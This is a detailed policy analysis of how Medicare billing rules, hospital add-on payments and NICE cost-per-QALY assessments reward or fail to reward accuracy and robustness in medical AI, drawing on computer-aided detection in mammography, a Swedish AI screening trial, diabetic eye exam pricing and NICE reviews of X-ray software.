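The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 new trials a year for each affected group, which had averaged 0.5 a year before. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted to the end of the data. Companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research for each additional dollar of expected annual revenue. After seven years, approvals of new vaccines rose too. But while flu vaccine trials rose from none to three a year between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, trials for measles, mumps and rubella did not increase, even though the compensation fund covered them.

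Finkelstein found no clear effect on earlier-stage research, though her measures, animal studies and patent filings, are imprecise. Only a third to two-fifths of the additional trials tested vaccines against a single disease. The rest tested combinations, which usually require less technical progress. The money seems mainly to have helped existing ideas through the last and most expensive stage of development. Finkelstein estimates that for most of the diseases, the additional research only took sales from existing vaccines and did not benefit society. For one disease, she estimates that the benefits of the additional research exceeded those of the higher vaccination rate itself.

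If AI companies respond in the same way, a new fee would first bring nearly finished products to market and do less for research on hard problems such as robustness. Software is cheaper to test than a vaccine, so the comparison is rough. The policies also rewarded any vaccine that would sell. They changed which diseases companies worked on, but the trial counts do not show whether companies tried harder to make vaccines safe.

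Medical devices are a closer comparison. Medicare's introduction in 1965 expanded insurance much more in some states than in others, and Clemens and Olsen (2021), in *Medicare and the Rise of American Medical Patenting*, found that patents for medical equipment rose most where coverage grew most. Using a model, they estimate that Medicare increased these patents by 20 to 30% nationally. This replaces an estimate of 40 to 50% in Clemens's earlier paper, *The Effect of U.S. Health Insurance Expansions on Medical Innovation*.

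In Clemens and Olsen's model, about half of the increase came from the larger market and half from ideas that doctors had while treating newly insured patients. Under plausible assumptions, the doctors' share could be between 25 and 75%. Case studies also support the idea that doctors contribute to invention. Clemens and Olsen cite research on 34 medical-equipment inventions, which found that physicians played a leading role in more than 80% of them. Payments that lead more people to use a product can therefore also improve it, because users notice its faults and suggest better designs.

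Expanding insurance coverage does not always increase research. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, and economists found no resulting change in early- or late-stage drug trials. Medicaid pays relatively low prices for drugs, which may be part of the reason.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

A payment for an early form of AI bears more directly on this question. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether each mark needs follow-up. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998, after promising results on selected sets of mammograms.

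According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, adoption of computer-aided detection (CAD) stayed below 5% until Medicare agreed to pay more for mammograms read with it. Low fees for reading mammograms had contributed to a shortage of radiologists, and the higher payment, which took effect in 2002, was meant to help. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

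The timing suggests that the fee caused most of this growth, but digital mammography spread in the same years and made CAD easier to install. There was also no comparison group of similar clinics without the fee. Still, the fee gave clinics a clear financial incentive to use CAD. Around 2015, Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid over $20, whether or not the software helped find any cancers. A clinic with 10,000 examinations a year would collect about $70,000 at the Medicare rate and more than $200,000 at the private rate.

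*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes an early study of CAD in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues analyzed data on 222,135 women at 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. At the seven facilities that introduced the software, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies became about 20% more frequent. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD belonged to women with breast cancer, too few to rule out chance. Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

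A much larger follow-up in 2011 covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, 25 of which used CAD, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. Specificity fell less than in the earlier study, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and the share of women called back for more tests rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Sensitivity did not change, and CAD did not help find invasive tumours at a smaller size or an earlier stage.

Both studies included older film images and radiologists who were new to CAD. Lehman's 2015 analysis of 625,625 examinations covered only digital mammograms, and its results held up when each radiologist's first year with the software was excluded. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* reports that the analysis found no improvement on any measure of accuracy. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was nearly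 identical, at 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it.

Among the 107 radiologists in the same data who used CAD only some of the time, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). This result needs caution because it comes from one subgroup, and the radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases. But an earlier experiment suggests how CAD could lower sensitivity. Radiologists were less likely to act on some visible tumours if the software had not marked them.

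None of these studies randomly assigned women to CAD, but all of them found no clear gain in accuracy, across different periods and types of image. Yet *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* puts the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year in the US. Medicare paid only $33.7 million in CAD fees for screening in 2008, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, so private insurers probably paid much of the total.

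In a commentary on the 2015 results, Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering CAD. Since 2017, US billing codes for mammography have included CAD in the price of the examination. A clinic now receives the same amount whether or not it uses CAD, so it has to justify the software's cost in some other way.

### Was the payment or the product at fault?

The payment did not create CAD's weakness. The first study ended in 2002, so the higher fee had little or no effect on the software it covered. One cause of the weakness was that engineers designed by hand the image features the programs looked for. These programs produced nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark that revealed a cancer that would otherwise have been missed. Neural networks that learn their own features began to outperform hand-designed features in computer vision only in 2012.

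The fee may have weakened the pressure to improve, because developers earned money when clinics used the software, and the clinics' fee did not depend on accuracy. If the multitasking argument is right, developers would then have put their effort into making CAD easier to sell and install. Wide use should also have helped them learn, if Clemens and Olsen are right about doctors' ideas. But developers could have learned a lot about convenience and very little about accuracy from millions of examinations, because radiologists notice an awkward control at once and may never learn of a missed cancer.

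This account is plausible but unproven, because the accuracy research studied radiologists, not the companies' engineering work. Slow progress after 2002 could equally reflect the limits of the technology.

British evidence suggests that the fee affected how clinics used CAD as well as how many bought it. In Britain, two readers normally examine each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it, and found similar performance. CAD could therefore do roughly the job of a second reader in Britain, even though it added nothing measurable to an American radiologist's reading.

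Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, used data from that trial to compare the costs of the two arrangements, including equipment and follow-up tests as well as reading time. Replacing the second reader with CAD still cost an additional £227 per 1,000 women in large screening units and £590 in small ones. A separate fee gave American clinics a financial reason to buy this kind of software that British units paying from their own budgets did not have.

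Payment therefore explains the rapid spread of CAD better than it explains its poor accuracy. Patients were harmed because CAD was both inaccurate and widely used. In 2001, when few clinics used it, its poor accuracy did little damage.

### Modern AI in Swedish screening

Newer software has done much better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read those with the highest risk. The software also marked suspicious areas, as CAD had done.

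Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that radiologists missed, were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish whether AI reduces such cancers. Earlier interim results showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

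The Swedish trial is stronger evidence than the American studies of CAD because it used random assignment. Their sensitivity figures can't be compared directly, since the studies counted missed cancers over different periods. The comparisons within each study are clearer. CAD did not improve on readings by one radiologist, while the Swedish software improved on readings by two.

The Swedish trial shows that one product can improve detection and throughput together, so an incentive to save reading time need not reduce accuracy. The trial does not show that better payment rules caused this success, because both groups belonged to the same health system and the software differed from CAD in its technology and in how radiologists used it. Where two readers are standard, a screening programme can save money by giving one of them other work. An American clinic that uses one reader has no second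 reading to eliminate, so the same product would need a different commercial case there.

### What a direct test would require

None of this research documents a payment rule changing an AI developer's engineering choices. The limb patents come closest to recording such choices, but they are from a different industry and century. The CAD evidence covers the fee, clinics' purchases and radiologists' results, but not what developers did.

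A direct test would need evidence of what companies worked on before and after a payer changed its terms. Patent texts provided that evidence for artificial limbs. For AI, researchers could use version histories, regulatory filings and records of how a company divides its engineers' time. They could also test successive versions of one product on the same undisclosed set of images. If later versions were faster but performed the same on difficult cases, that would show the company had focused on speed, which researchers could not learn from sales figures.

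The test would also need a comparison, since AI improves quickly whatever payers do. Researchers could compare two countries where a fee began at different times, or two similar diseases where the fee covers software for only one. But a company that sells to both markets may build one product for all its customers, which would hide the effect. For CAD, the most useful comparison would be to run versions released before and after 2002 on the same mammograms, along with versions from companies whose customers received no separate fee.

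## What do medical billing codes reward?

Medicare's separate fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography was the same whether or not the software helped find a cancer. Newer medical AI tools must pass more checks before American insurers pay for them. Once a tool passes, payment still depends mainly on how often clinicians use it and how much each use seems to cost.

### Four steps to a payment

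A medical AI tool needs authorisation, coverage, a billing code and a price before it earns a separate fee. To get authorisation, the developer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the tool is safe and effective for a stated purpose. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes reimbursement, the dollar amount paid for a service, from coverage, the likelihood that the insurer will pay when a patient has a medical reason for the service.

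A clinic's income from a tool is therefore *N × k × p*, where *N* is the number of uses, *k* the share that insurers cover and *p* the price. With 10,000 uses, 60% coverage and a price of $50, the clinic receives $300,000. Raising any of the three by 10% adds $30,000. Accuracy can affect income indirectly, by changing these factors. For example, the American Diabetes Association updated its standards of care to support autonomous AI for diabetic eye exams, which it probably would not have done if the results had been poor. Its support gives doctors a reason to order the exam and insurers a reason to cover it.

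The clinic usually pays the developer, through a licence or a charge per use. The price *p* limits what the clinic will pay, unless the tool also saves staff time or brings in other business.

### The American Medical Association's codes

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, maintains the standard list of codes for medical services. Applicants for a permanent code, in Category I, must show that the FDA has authorised any device involved, that many doctors across the country already perform the service, and that published research supports its effectiveness. Temporary codes for emerging services, in Category III, require less evidence and let insurers and researchers count how often doctors use a service. They normally expire after five years unless the AMA renews or upgrades them. Medicare's fee schedule for doctors sets no national price for them,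 and Medicare's regional contractors decide whether to pay and how much. Category II codes record quality measures and bring in no payment of their own.

A permanent code requires widespread use, so a company with a temporary one has a strong reason to pursue volume. Hospitals hesitate to adopt a tool without dependable payment, so the company may have to subsidise early use. A very accurate tool for a rare disease may never be used widely enough to qualify for a permanent code.

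The AMA also sorts AI services into three classes by how much of the work the software does. Assistive software detects something that may matter, as CAD does when it marks a spot on a mammogram. Augmentative software measures or analyses, for example by calculating blood flow in the heart's arteries. Doctors interpret the output of both. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. The AMA's three levels of autonomous software range from suggesting what to do next to starting treatment unless a clinician objects. Other organisations use simpler terms. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a workshop report from an institute that evaluates health technology, calls any tool that supports a clinician's decisions "assistive".

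Classifying a tool as autonomous helps describe the service but does not set its price. Payment is no higher when the tool works alone, and Medicare's formula for doctors' fees may even make it lower.

### Fees built from time and equipment

Medicare calculates most doctors' fees by adding up the resources that a service requires. Apart from regional adjustments, the fee is

*F × (W + E + L)*

where *W* is the clinician's work, *E* the expense of running the practice, *L* the cost of liability insurance and *F* a dollar amount per unit. When software makes a diagnosis alone, there is no clinician's work to count, so almost the whole fee has to come from *E*. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, prices the direct part of this expense from suppliers' invoices. A developer that cuts its price therefore risks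 lowering the fee that its customers receive.

When a clinician stays involved, this formula rewards throughput, but perhaps only for a while. Suppose a doctor earns $60 for a reading that takes ten minutes, and AI reduces the time to six. Her income rises from $360 to $600 an hour. If Medicare later cuts the fee proportionally to $36, she earns $360 an hour again and no longer has a financial reason to pay for the software. Until then, Medicare saves nothing. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) raises the possibility that Medicare will keep paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. PHTI warns that total spending would then rise, because each doctor could treat more patients at the old fee.

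The cost of software per use is also hard to define. If a hospital pays $400,000 a year for an unlimited licence, each use costs $400 at 1,000 uses a year and $100 at 4,000. A Medicare fee based on average cost would then fall by three-quarters only because more patients had received the service. A charge per use, often called a per-click fee, gives Medicare a steadier figure, but the developer chooses that figure. Discoveries in Health Policy's *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (2026), a post on a policy blog, notes that a per-click fee can look like a cost, a royalty or an incentive to use the software more.

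### The hospital add-on for new technology

The new technology add-on payment is a temporary exception to Medicare's single payment for an inpatient stay. To qualify, a technology must be new, too expensive for the standard payment to cover adequately, and a substantial clinical improvement on existing care. Abràmoff and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the add-on lasts three years and covers at most 65% of the technology's cost. The hospital receives it only for stays that cost more than the standard payment. The first AI products to qualify were Viz LVO, which detects strokes, and Caption Guidance, which is used in heart ultrasound.

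*CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*, a summary from the American College of Radiology, lists a more recent approval, BriefCase-Triage, which flags potentially urgent findings on CT scans. Its maximum add-on is $137.53 per case in fiscal year 2027. The maximum is 65% of the tool's cost, which implies a cost of about $212. A rival that did the same job for $106 would bring the hospital at most $69. The hospital would still prefer the rival, since it pays the other 35% itself, but it would save only $37 per case instead of $106. The add-on therefore weakens price competition. If a tool speeds up treatment so much that a stay costs less than the standard payment, the hospital gets no add-on for that stay, although it keeps the savings.

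Until now, CMS has assumed that any product in a special FDA approval programme was new and a clinical improvement. According to the California Hospital Association, developers of such products only had to show that the products were costly in order to qualify. Starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, CMS will require every applicant to demonstrate substantial clinical improvement. This gives developers a stronger reason to run clinical studies before they apply, but better results will not earn them a larger payment, because the maximum still depends on what the product costs.

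### Outpatient payment groups

Medicare sorts hospital outpatient services into groups called ambulatory payment classifications. A clinical group contains similar services with similar costs, and Medicare updates its price each year using hospitals' data. A New Technology group is a cost band for services that Medicare does not yet have enough data to place in a clinical group. Medicare pays the midpoint of the band for each service in it. The American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) gives the example of software that assesses plaque, the fatty deposits in heart arteries. The 2026 payment for it was $950.50, the midpoint of the $901 to $1,000 band.

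To enter a New Technology group, a developer has to show what the service costs and that it does not belong in an existing group. The service can move into a higher band on evidence that it costs more, but not on evidence that the software misses less plaque.

Medicare can also "package" software into the price of a scan or procedure, as it has with computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. Packaging discourages unnecessary use, but it also discourages providers from buying software that mainly benefits patients or other providers.

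### Software as a Medical Service

In July 2026 CMS proposed a common category for clinical software in outpatient departments, called Software as a Medical Service. It had previously called such products Software as a Service, a term that most people use for ordinary cloud software. The category covers software that supports clinical decisions by analysing data with an algorithm, such as programs that examine images or estimate a patient's risk. It does not include billing programs or electronic health records.

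*CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that Medicare designed its payment systems for services that consume material resources, whereas the value of this software comes from proprietary algorithms that a company can supply to more patients at little extra cost. To address this, CMS proposed to designate 36 codes as Software as a Medical Service. It would move 21 of them from clinical groups to New Technology groups at roughly their 2026 prices. It also proposed to move ten codes for software that analyses laboratory results from the laboratory fee schedule to New Technology groups.

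CMS intended these changes to be temporary while it worked on a better way to value software. According to the ACR, software already in New Technology groups would stay there in 2027, and CMS would not reprice it from claims data. A fixed price lets hospitals and developers keep what they save by cutting costs, but a developer that spends more on robustness cannot recover the money through a higher fee.

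CMS also asked whether to reduce payment when a patient has several services at once. Under Medicare's usual discount, a hospital receives the full price for the most expensive procedure and half for the others. For two software analyses priced at $900 and $600, it would receive $1,200 instead of $1,500. Discoveries in Health Policy points out that the discount could change the business model for software that hospitals often use alongside other procedures. Hospitals would have less reason to run one more analysis on every scan.

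The proposal to move laboratory software from laboratory fees to outpatient prices was more controversial. CMS argued that a second analysis of existing results is not a laboratory test, because it does not require a certified laboratory. A later post on Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) objected that producing a result with software can still be laboratory medicine, since radiologists also work entirely with digital images. The move would change prices little at first, because CMS planned to match the existing laboratory fees as closely as the bands allowed. It could matter more later, because Medicare bases most laboratory fees on what private insurers pay, while outpatient prices start from hospitals' costs.

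CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 4, 2026 (Halleman, 2026, *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027*). Bettelheim reports that Medicare recognised software as a medical service for reimbursement purposes in a payment rule that month. Officials were still deciding how to value certain AI services and were asking companies for advice. The final rule therefore left the valuation method open. The figures of 36, 21 and ten codes come from the July proposal, and the final list may differ. A separate CMS plan from the same month favours paying for results, which Medicare is already testing for chronic diseases in its ACCESS programme.

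### The price of a diabetic eye exam

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices any change, so patients need regular eye exams. Many never see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous system that diagnoses this damage in primary care clinics. A robotic camera photographs the retina, and the software produces a report that no human reviews. The clinic refers only patients with signs of disease to a specialist.

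The service has its own permanent code, 92229, and was the first autonomous AI to receive a national Medicare price. In 2024 the outpatient rate was $58. Abràmoff and colleagues compare five pricing methods and use this system to argue for a particular way of setting prices. Two of the seven authors, including Abràmoff, disclose a financial interest in the system.

| Method | Basis for the price | Their assessment |
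|---|---|---|
| Cost-effective value | Extra spending that would follow if patients went without the service | Unlikely to save money |
| Substitution value | What insurers pay a person for the same service | Unlikely to save money |
| Total cost of ownership | Research, testing and running costs | Affordable only for wealthy health systems |
| Marginal cost | The cost of examining one more patient | Too low to sustain developers |
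| Access-maximizing value | Current spending, divided among everyone who needs the service | The most attractive option |

The access-maximizing value is the price per exam at which a payer could examine every patient who needs it without changing its total spending. If *n* patients need an exam, a share *c* of them get one, and each exam costs *v*, the payer spends *vnc*. Spending the same amount on all *n* patients would pay for exams at *vc* each. With invented figures, if a $145 exam reaches 40% of patients, the access-maximizing value is $58. For every 1,000 patients, the payer would still spend $58,000 but would get 1,000 exams instead of 400.

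The calculation assumes that the payer is willing to keep total spending the same and that the AI can reach everyone. It also leaves out the cost of care after the exam. If the software refers 200 of the 1,000 patients to a specialist at $145 each, total spending rises by half, to $87,000. A tool with more false alarms would cost the payer more while earning the same $58. The formula also gives a lower price where fewer patients get exams, even though the need for a new service is greater there. If only 20% got exams, the price would be $29.

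A low price affects the product's design as well as the number of patients it reaches. Abràmoff and colleagues describe a system's economic value as an important constraint during development, alongside accuracy, lack of bias and suitability for the clinic. Suppose a simple camera costs $15,000 and a better scanner $60,000, and each lasts five years in a clinic that examines 300 patients a year. The camera costs $10 per exam and the scanner $40. If the fee is $58, the scanner leaves only $18 for everything else, including staff and software. The developer would therefore design its system for the cheaper camera, even if the scanner found more disease.

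Cheap, less accurate equipment may be the right choice for patients if it makes an exam available to more of them. An exam that detects 85% of disease and reaches 80% of patients finds 68% of all cases, while one that detects 95% but reaches only 40% finds 38%. But the fee favours cheap equipment whether or not the gain in access outweighs the loss of accuracy.

### No extra payment for accuracy or robustness

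Medicare does not pay more for a more accurate or more robust AI tool under any code or payment group in these systems. Suppose one authorised eye-exam tool misses 13 of every 100 cases and a competitor misses five. A clinic can bill the same code for the same fee with either one. The claim does not have to include evidence that the tool works on the clinic's patients or that the latest version performs as well as the one in the original study.

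Accuracy still has commercial value because it helps a company obtain authorisation, a permanent code, the hospital add-on and recommendations from medical societies. These are mostly pass-or-fail decisions, so a developer has a strong reason to reach the required standard and a much weaker one to exceed it. Better results can also attract customers, but only if clinics can recognise them, whereas additional uses always bring in more money under a fee per use.

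Medicare ties some hospital payments to quality. Hospitals that do not meet its outpatient quality reporting requirements lose two percentage points of their annual price increase. Hospitals can also voluntarily report how often CT scans involve too much radiation or produce inadequate images. Neither provision measures the errors of the software that reads the scans. A comparable measure for AI would need a reliable count of missed disease, which is harder to obtain than a radiation dose.

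### Which codes clinicians use

Insurance claims show which AI services clinicians bill for, but few published studies have examined them. In 2023 Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion US claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for codes created for medical AI. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses had more than 10,000 claims each: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

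Medicare paid separately for both the analysis of blood flow in heart arteries and the retinal exam, which fits the view that payment encourages adoption. The size of the fee alone doesn't explain their growth, because the blood flow analysis had the highest software price that MedPAC listed for 2024 and the retinal exam had the lowest. Both services also had clear clinical uses and an early start, so the claims data cannot show how much of their growth was due to payment.

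Claims also omit much of the use of AI. A hospital that uses triage software during an inpatient stay, or buys software to help radiologists read faster, may never submit a separate code for it. The study therefore measured only the AI use that was billed. The study is also too old to describe the market in 2026. The 36 codes in the proposal show that Medicare now recognises a wide range of software, from fracture-risk estimates to brain-scan measurements, but they do not show how many patients receive each service.

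### The case for and against paying per use

Paying for each use lets a small clinic adopt a tool without buying it outright. It also lets the developer recover the cost of research and testing, which a price equal to marginal cost would not. Bettelheim cites a finding by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, that limited reimbursement has led health systems to favour AI for administrative work because its financial benefits are more reliable.

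Under capitation, an insurer pays a provider a fixed amount per patient, regardless of how many services it delivers. This gives the provider a reason to adopt tools that reduce costs, but the provider has to pay for the software, retraining and new procedures immediately, while the savings may come years later and go partly to others. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that reward them for controlling total costs, in which only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic condition. The survey was not specifically about AI, but it suggests that a financial interest in savings is not enough to ensure adoption.

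The main objection to paying per use is that the insurer pays the full fee each time, even though one more use of the software costs almost nothing. The experts invited to the PHTI workshop, who included insurers, health systems and developers, judged that new codes for autonomous AI would probably increase volume and spending unless prices were low and depended on results.

If an additional exam costs $2 to perform and is worth $10 to the patient, society gains from it, even though the insurer loses by paying $58. Waste comes from exams that lead to unnecessary follow-up or take clinicians' time from more useful work. The amount of waste depends on which patients the clinic examines.

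Suppose a clinic examines 10,000 patients with software that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 20% of the patients have the disease, the software finds 1,800 cases and raises 800 false alarms. At $58 per exam, the insurer pays $322 for each case found. If only 1% have the disease, the software finds 90 cases and raises 990 false alarms, and the insurer pays $6,444 for each case found. The clinic collects $580,000 either way. Raising specificity to 95% would halve the false alarms without changing the clinic's payment.

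An insurer could limit coverage to patients at higher risk, or lower the price as use grows. PHTI recommends starting with rates high enough to encourage early adoption and reducing them as costs fall and evidence accumulates. The participants recognised that a lower fee might lead providers to avoid AI or offer it only to patients for whom it is profitable. A developer that expects the cut would also have reason to sell as much as possible beforehand, when the least is known about how the product performs in ordinary use.

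The effect of a lower fee also depends on the clinic's contract with the developer. If the developer charges $30 per use, a clinic that is paid $58 per exam has $28 left for staff and other expenses. If the clinic has an unlimited licence, it keeps the full $58 from each additional exam. Cutting the clinic's fee to $30 would leave nothing for staff under the per-use contract, but a clinic with an unlimited licence would still gain from examining more patients.

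## What must an AI system prove to a health technology assessor?

In health technology assessment (HTA), experts judge whether a product improves patients' health enough to justify its cost to the health system, whereas Medicare's fees mostly follow what a service costs to provide. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out these assessments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. NICE's method can in principle put a value on any property of an AI tool that affects patients, including robustness, but in practice only if somebody has measured that property.

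### From evidence to a funding decision

Assessors begin by choosing a comparator, the care that patients would get without the product. For software that reads X-rays, this is usually a clinician reading alone. Assessors then estimate how outcomes would differ with the product. Better accuracy counts only as far as it changes what happens to patients, for example through earlier treatment.

To compare unlike benefits, assessors convert them into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half that quality of life. They also add up the difference in costs, including software, staff time, follow-up tests and later treatment. The cost per QALY is the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs:

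*(C₁ − C₀) / (Q₁ − Q₀)*

*C₁* and *Q₁* are costs and QALYs with the product, and *C₀* and *Q₀* are the same quantities without it.

The threshold is the most that the health system will normally pay for one QALY. It is supposed to reflect the health that other patients lose when money goes to the new product, but NICE's long-standing range of £20,000 to £30,000 was not based on measurements of that loss. In April 2026 the government raised the range to £25,000 to £35,000 (NICE, 2026), partly to support the life sciences industry. NICE evaluates roughly 70 medicines or new uses of medicines a year and already recommends 91% of them. It expects the change to add three to five recommendations a year. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000.

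Uncertainty matters most near the threshold. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that under the old range, a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY to be recommended for routine use. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee also considered how uncertain the estimate was and how innovative the product was. A company whose product falls in that band can therefore gain from a better study even if the estimate doesn't change.

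NICE also has an evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, which it revised in 2022 to cover AI. The standards are stricter for riskier products. For a diagnostic tool, the company should provide evidence that the tool is effective and that its benefits appear in ordinary use. It should also agree with the evaluator on a plan for measuring changes in performance over time. The written standards therefore cover robustness as well as accuracy.

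### What a scan is worth

A hypothetical AI tool helps radiologists find lung cancer on chest X-rays. In every 1,000 scans, it helps them find two cancers early that would otherwise be found late, and each early discovery adds 1.5 QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY, the three QALYs are worth £75,000, or £75 a scan. The tool also saves radiologists three minutes per scan, which is worth £6 at £120 an hour. A fee per reading rewards the saved time far more directly than the early discoveries, but in this calculation the early discoveries are worth more than 12 times as much.

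Suppose the tool also has a rare fault. On one scan in 10,000, it marks an obvious tumour as normal, the radiologist accepts the result, and the patient loses 5 QALYs. The lost health averages £12.50 a scan, about twice the value of the saved time. An assessor who knew about the fault would credit the developer for removing it.

A typical study of 2,000 scans has an 82% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 scans, and the model would then estimate the loss at zero. If the study included one failure, the estimated rate would be one in 2,000 and the estimated loss £62.50 a scan, five times too high. No result from a study of this size could give the right figure. Ruling out a fault this rare would take about 30,000 scans without a failure, and researchers would have to follow the patients for long enough to notice a missed tumour.

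Even a known fault might not affect the decision. If the software costs £36 a scan, the net cost is £30,000 per 1,000 scans after subtracting the value of the time saved. Without the fault, those scans gain 3 QALYs, at £10,000 per QALY. The fault reduces the gain to 2.5 QALYs and raises the cost per QALY to £12,000, which is still far below the threshold, so the NHS would accept the tool either way.

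The developer profits from the repair only if its price depends on the tool's value. The highest price that meets the threshold is £81 a scan without the fault and £68.50 with it. A company that negotiates up to that limit could earn £12.50 more per scan by fixing the fault, provided it could prove the improvement. A company that charges £36 to match its competitors would earn nothing extra from the repair.

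### Fractures and lung cancer

NICE uses early value assessments for promising products with limited evidence. Its two assessments of AI for X-rays had quite different results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) covers software that helps staff in urgent care, and *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) covers software for patients referred by their family doctor.

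| | Fractures | Suspected lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Products assessed | 5 | 14 |
| Evidence | 16 studies, but none comparing staff with and without one of the products | 11 studies, and nothing on 10 of the products |
| Economic analysis | Exploratory model at £20,000 per QALY | Outline of a future model and a simple budget estimate |
| Recommendation | NHS use of four products for two years while companies collect evidence; research only for the fifth | Research only |
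| Further data demanded | Accuracy in urgent care, referrals, treatment changes, harm from missed fractures, software failures, set-up costs | Accuracy alongside a clinician, CT referrals, time to diagnosis, costs, software failures, results for difficult images |

In most of the fracture studies, staff detected more fractures with AI and raised no more false alarms. In one study of emergency physicians, sensitivity rose from 61% to 74%. But most of the studies used old images, and the readers saw each X-ray without the patient or the case notes. Some studies even used the software's own result to help decide whether a fracture was present, which tends to overstate the software's accuracy. Readers without AI also did worse than clinical experts would expect in practice, so AI may help less in a real clinic.

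The model converted accuracy into QALYs using rough assumptions. It assumed that a patient with a missed fracture was in pain for two to four weeks and then came back. The committee pointed out that a delay can also mean a different operation or a further injury, so the model probably undervalued each fracture found. It also probably overstated the harm of a false alarm for a broken hip, because it assumed that the patient would have unnecessary surgery, when doctors would normally order another scan first.

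Three of the products did better than unaided reading, but in most cases the 95% confidence interval included zero, so the data were compatible with no benefit or a net loss. Some companies had not supplied a price, and the model used a notional £1 per scan. Changing the price by up to £3 made little difference to the results, which changed substantially only with large changes in accuracy.

NICE accepted this much uncertainty because it considered the clinical risk low. A radiologist or reporting radiographer still writes the definitive report on each X-ray, usually within days or weeks, and can catch a fracture that both the software and the urgent care staff missed. The committee also warned that staff might come to rely on the software and look less carefully for other conditions. It suggested that staff read each image before seeing the AI's result.

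The lung cancer software had weaker evidence. It also had less protection against error, because it would assist the person who writes the definitive report. The first search found no studies of patients referred by GPs. A wider search found six studies of specialists working with AI and five of AI working alone. All 11 used past cases, and only one clearly concerned GP referrals. None suggested that AI made reading faster. The committee couldn't tell whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and concluded that the software should not inform clinical care outside research. Hospitals already using it could continue under a formal evaluation, with a clinician reviewing every image.

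The committee did see promise in software that sorts the queue so that patients with suspicious X-rays get a CT scan sooner. In the later randomised trial, prioritisation did not shorten that wait, which supports the committee's caution. But the government had already announced the fund behind the English chest diagnostics programme in June 2023, three months before the guidance. NICE now lists the fund among the initiatives that will help produce the missing evidence.

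The threshold did not determine either decision. The fracture tools were cheap enough to pass under most assumptions, and the lung cancer tools had no usable estimate to compare with it. The most useful next step for both groups of developers was a prospective study in ordinary NHS practice, which is expensive and could expose weaknesses.

### Results that do not transfer between sites

The main objection to the lung cancer studies was that their patients probably differed from those a GP refers. Hospital inpatients and people in emergency departments are more likely to have the disease, and to have it at a later stage, when it is easier to see. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software finds 90% of large tumours and 50% of small ones. Its sensitivity would be 82% in a hospital study where 80% of the tumours are large, but 62% among GP referrals if only 30% are large.

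The comparator varies between sites too. In the fracture studies, one product raised radiologists' sensitivity from 92% to 95%, while other products raised emergency staff's sensitivity by 9 to 15 percentage points. A small clinic with inexperienced staff may therefore gain a lot from the software. A hospital where a specialist reports every X-ray before the patient leaves would gain much less, because the specialist would find most of the fractures anyway.

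An average can hide such differences. If the tool in the scan example found four extra early cancers per 1,000 scans at half of all hospitals and none at the rest, it would still be worth £75 a scan on average. A developer that studied it only in the first group of hospitals could report £150. Improving the tool's performance in the second group would benefit patients, but that study would not measure the benefit.

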